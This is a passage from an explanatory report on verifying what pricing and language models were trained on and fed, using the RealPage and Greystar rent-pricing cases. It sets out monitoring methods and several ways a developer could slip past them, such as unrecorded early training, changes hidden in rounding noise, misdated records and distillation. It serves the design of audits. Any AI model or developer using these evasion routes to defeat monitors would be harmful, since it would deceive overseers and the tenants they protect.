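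These methods suit a runtime restriction because they rerun the model with the declared context. Suppose a company claims that a chatbot answered only from one landlord's leases, but the company secretly added a rival's lease to the context. The internal calculations in the checker's rerun should then differ from those in the original run. But the low error rates come from particular experiments, most of them on changes to the model, and don't show how reliably the methods would detect one extra rent in a context of 100,000 tokens.

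The checker also needs the model's weights. A court-appointed monitor could reasonably demand them, but an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot will not have them.

### What a person or another system feeds in

Suppose the landlord phones a rival, learns that it has just signed a lease at $2,200, and enters that figure into the software. Access controls, logs and attestation will show that the approved program used an approved field, and rerunning the program will produce the same recommendation. The landlord could also keep the rival's figure out of the system and raise the maximum daily price increase instead. Another company's software could send confidential rents through a data feed labelled as public.

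Evidence of these exchanges has to be found outside the checked system, in sources such as emails, phone records and interviews. Greystar employees who work on pricing or property management must attest, under penalty of perjury, that they have not solicited or used competitors' nonpublic data to set rents. If the court appoints a monitor, the monitor will check Greystar's internal revenue managers and up to 15 other employees a year. According to the Justice Department, Greystar managed about 950,000 apartments in 2025, so these checks could easily miss a phone call between two local managers.

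Pricing software could make such exchanges easier to investigate by requiring a source for every typed-in rent. If the landlord claimed that the $2,200 came from a website, the monitor could compare it with a saved copy of the page. If the landlord cited a visit to the leasing office, the monitor could ask who went and when. A landlord could still lie, but the monitor would have a record of the claim to check against the rival's emails.

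## How can anyone check what a model was trained on?

A monitor can find out whether pricing software looks up a rival's lease by changing the lease and running the software again. This test doesn't work for training, because changing a record today has no effect on weights that already exist. To see whether the lease shaped them, the monitor would have to train a second model without it and compare the two:

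```
effect = answer of the model trained with the record
         − answer of the model trained without it
```

The difference is usually tiny for a single record, and random variation between training runs can hide it. Suppose leaving out the lease changes a recommendation by three cents, while two runs on identical data differ by two dollars because they started from different random weights. The monitor couldn't tell whether the lease had affected the recommendation.

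Repeated retraining is affordable for a small pricing model but not for a large language model, so outsiders usually have to test the finished model or inspect records the developer kept during training.

### The trace one document leaves

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues made this comparison for a real language model, OLMo 2 1B. The Allen Institute for AI, which built the model, has published the training data and the order in which it used the data. The team could therefore repeat one stage of training, covering 50 billion tokens, and change only the documents they inserted. They sorted documents into 7,814 pairs of similar length and difficulty from the same kind of source, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. For the model trained without the inserted documents, they used the one from the institute's own run.

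Inserting a previously unseen document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable, relative to the document's partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gain varied so much between documents that one document's score is weak evidence. Random differences between runs accounted for only about an eighth of that variation. A bigger cause seems to be that the insertions also changed the model's predictions about documents it had never seen, some much more than others.

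### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item, such as a passage of text, was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the probability the model assigns to the passage. Because models also assign high probability to predictable writing, stronger versions compare the model's probability with those from reference models trained without the passage.

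Early results looked better than they were. Several studies used documents from before a model's knowledge cutoff as training examples and later documents as the comparison. They reported scores of about 0.8 on a measure called AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training document above a random outside one (guessing scores 0.5). But the two groups also differed in age, so a test could succeed by recognising newer topics. In controlled comparisons, the tests often barely beat guessing, as Duan and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*

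In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, to find out whether better tests would help. The strongest test beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained with the usual single pass through the data. When they trained a small model with two passes through half the data, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. They found no correlation between how easily the test recognised a text and how easily someone could extract it, so a low membership score doesn't mean that a model can't reproduce the text.

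Anyone making an accusation needs to know what share of training documents a test identifies (its true-positive rate) when the share of other documents it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate) is low. Banaei and colleagues' main test identified 3.8% of training documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows the results a publisher could expect from running this test on 10,000 articles.

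| Articles really in the training data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 190 | 50 | 79% |
| 500 | 19 | 95 | 17% |
| 20 | About 1 | About 100 | Under 1% |

The same result can be fairly good evidence or nearly worthless, depending on how many of the articles the developer probably used. In every row, the test misses 96% of the training articles, so an unflagged article may well have been in the training data.

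These figures also assume an ideal reference, the same model trained without the inserted documents, which no outsider has. Without any reference, none of the tests identified more than 1.6% of the training documents. Documents are much easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. For scientific papers, the true-positive rate rose from 6% after one insertion to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each.

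It can also be unclear what counts as the same document. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with it, and that a paraphrase in the training data can reveal the same sensitive facts as the original without matching it.

### Whole collections and planted text

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a collection. It works much better than testing a single item because small effects add up across the collection. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting the training, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was an earlier published version of the model.

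The comparison documents have to be very similar to the ones being tested. Scientific papers that the team never inserted still became about 4% more probable per token because the model had trained on other papers like them, and this was nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper. A publisher that compared its articles with general web text could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had trained on them.

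Rights holders can create their own comparison by planting marker text. Suppose the Nashville newspaper writes 1,000 random strings of words, picks one at random to hide in its web pages and keeps the other 999 secret. If a model wasn't trained on those pages, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that it will assign the planted string the highest probability of the thousand. The newspaper needs a way to measure these probabilities, but it doesn't need a reference model.

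The newspaper has to plant the string before the developer collects the pages, and a filter for strange text may remove it. A single copy may also affect the model too little to detect. Even a clear result shows only that the developer trained on marked text, which could have come from another site's copy.

Tests of a finished model can give good evidence that a developer trained it on a collection of records, and sometimes on a single record that appeared many times in the training data. They can't show that the developer left something out, as a training-time restriction requires.

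### Records of the training run

A developer can prepare for a check by making a signed data inventory. Before training starts, it calculates a fingerprint of every training record, signs the list of fingerprints and gives it to a monitor. The inventory shows only what the developer declared, and the developer may also have trained on other data.

To test that, the monitor needs evidence from the training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers save their training code, the order of the data and regular snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints. The monitor can pick two neighbouring checkpoints, retrain from the earlier one on the declared data and check whether the result matches the later one. The saved checkpoints have to go back to the random weights the model started with. Otherwise, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points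 out, a developer could train on private data first and then record only the later training on approved data.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) turns this idea into a "proof-of-training-data" protocol. The developer calculates a random seed from the fingerprints of all its data, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. Changing one record would change the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints. A model also predicts data it has just seen unusually well. If a checkpoint does no better on the data that supposedly came just before it than on other data, the monitor retrains that part of the run.

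The team tested the protocol mainly on GPT-2 with 124 million weights and checked the memory effect on models with up to 1 billion. Sampling 1% of the data took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. But the monitor can't test a model's memory of undeclared data, so a modest amount of it in a few parts of the run can go undetected. This is why, according to Choi and colleagues, the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model then generates much of its own data during training.

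*Hawkeye* (2026) explains that rounding differences between chips also affect retraining. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A monitor has to tolerate such differences, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide a small change among them.

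The company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and published all its pretraining data (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026). Gensyn fixed the order of every operation in training, so anyone can replay any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. Many volunteers could therefore divide the work of checking the whole run. Training this way cost about five times as much as with standard software.

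Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found a compromise that needs less computation. Their software signs a record of every update, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after, and replays a random 1% of updates. If a developer slipped undeclared data into 300 updates, the replays would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, but the chance is only 1% for a single update. The fast version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the checking program, which runs on the developer's own machines.

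### Proofs and protected hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing its private inputs. It would suit a company that wants to keep its clients' leases confidential, but generating the proof is slow. *zkDL* (2023) describes a system that proves each training update in less than a second, but for a network with only 10 million weights.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied such proofs to models with up to 13 billion weights, but only for fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. The proofs don't cover how the developer trained the fixed weights. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks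 on one chip.

Some systems with similar names prove something other than what a model was trained on. For example, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses. The method takes 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model.

Attestation is much faster. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used it to fingerprint training records as the program read them, so attackers who control the storage can't swap records unnoticed. The paper left training across many machines for later work and excluded physical attacks, such as the one that extracted secret keys in *TEE.fail*.

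The hardware for larger runs is improving. On Nvidia's H100 chips, the protected mode leaves the chip's own memory and its direct links to other chips unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links between the next generation of chips.

| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost |
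|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' protocol | 124 million weights for the full tests, 1 billion for the memory effect | From 1.3% of the training computation |
| Liu and Sharma's signed record | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Donaghy and colleagues' exact replay | 1.6 billion | About five times the cost of ordinary training |
| Liao and colleagues' zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion, fine-tuning only | About 1,000 times the time of each step |
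| Chantasantitam and colleagues' attestation | 124 million for full training, 8 billion for fine-tuning | Up to 5.6% and 1.4% more time, on top of the protected mode's own slowdown |

None of these tests covered the full training of a model close to the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Signed records and attestation have low overheads, so the harder problems in scaling them seem to be coordinating thousands of chips and covering reinforcement learning.

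### Why a claim of unlearning is hard to check

Suppose a company trains a very simple model that learns only the average of three rents, $1,900, $2,000 and $2,100, which is $2,000. If the tenant who pays $2,000 asks the company to remove their record, and the company retrains the model on the other two rents, the average is still $2,000. Nobody can tell from that number whether the company retrained the model or ignored the request.

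Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a company could claim to have unlearned a record from a neural network without changing the model at all. They conclude that a company can only prove that it ran a particular procedure, and that the procedure must leave evidence an auditor can inspect.

Another response is to define unlearning by the model's behavior. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also says that auditors generally can't check whether a model meets a definition based on comparison with a retrained model, and proposes a statistical test of the outputs instead. Such a test suits a rule about what users may see, but not an order to delete data.

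RealPage had to retrain any model built on forbidden records. The monitor could check a retrained model by training the same model on the permitted records, with the same software and random seed. If the weights match exactly, any forbidden records RealPage also used had no effect on them. For a language model, the monitor would usually have to rely on signed records of the retraining instead.

### Was every record at least a year old?

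To check RealPage's 12-month rule, a monitor needs an inventory of the training records, evidence that RealPage trained on nothing else, and a reliable date for each record. The monitor also needs lease end dates, because the rule excludes active leases.

The monitor can easily compare the dates with the rule, and might not need to see the leases. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a fine-tuning run used only admissible batches from a dataset the developer had committed to in advance. A rule-maker could define "admissible" by age. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a similar system, ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and later answers an auditor's questions with proofs. The auditor could ask for the newest date in the dataset.

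Such a proof is reliable only if the dates are correct. If an engineer changes a lease's start date from June 2026 to June 2025, the proof will still pass. Dates can also be wrong by mistake, as when incorrect library dates let later volumes into TypewriterLM's pre-1913 training text.

RealPage could guard against false dates by sending the monitor a fingerprint of each lease on the day it arrives. A lease whose fingerprint the monitor has held for 12 months must be at least 12 months old, whatever date the file now gives. For leases that arrived before the system started, the monitor could compare a random sample with the landlords' signed copies.

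Correct dates don't rule out recent information. Suppose RealPage trained one model on last month's leases, used it to estimate how likely each tenant in its 2024 records was to renew, and then trained its official model on those estimates. Every record would have a correct 2024 date, but the estimates would reflect last month's market. The monitor can catch this only if the inventory gives the origin of every figure. If a figure came from another model, or if RealPage started from an existing model's weights and fine-tuned them, the monitor needs that other model's inventory too.

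Engineers could also train 100 models on old leases and keep the one that best predicts last month's leases. No recent lease would appear in the inventory, but the choice would still pass on a little recent information, at most about seven bits (log₂ 100). The judgment's definition of "Model Training" probably covers this, because it includes any analysis of data to create or adjust a model.

Testing the finished model could help detect all these evasions. The monitor would train a reference model on genuine old records, then compare how well the two models predict leases signed in the past year. If RealPage's model does clearly better and the monitor can rule out differences in design as the cause, recent information probably got into it. The effect of a small leak would be hard to distinguish from chance.

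### Would disclosure laws reveal a breach?

Two laws require AI developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of generative AI systems available to Californians.

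| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but describes private data only in general terms | A high-level summary, including the datasets' sources or owners |
| Dates | The latest date of collection, and the period of any web scraping | The period of collection, and when the developer first used the datasets |
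| Data from other models | Whether the provider used it, and which models on the market produced it | Whether the developer used synthetic data |
| Individual records | No | No |

Neither law would help anyone detect a misdated lease. RealPage's models predict applications and renewals, so they are probably neither general-purpose nor generative, in which case the laws wouldn't apply to them. Even if the laws did apply, RealPage could truthfully report that it collects leases every day without disclosing how old the leases it trains on are.

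The EU template would do more to reveal distillation than California's law, because it requires providers to name the models whose outputs they trained on. California's law requires developers to disclose only whether they used synthetic data. Neither requires a full inventory of the other model's training data, so a reader couldn't trace forbidden data through a chain of models.

The published dates would be more useful under a rule that imposed an old knowledge cutoff on language models. A record can't be newer than the day the developer collected it, so if the developer truthfully states when it stopped collecting, none of the training data is newer than that date. Outsiders can also test the date. If a developer states that it stopped collecting in March 2025 and its model, without search, describes unpredictable events from that August, the summary is wrong. This test could expose a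 large breach, but a few recent documents would probably go unnoticed.
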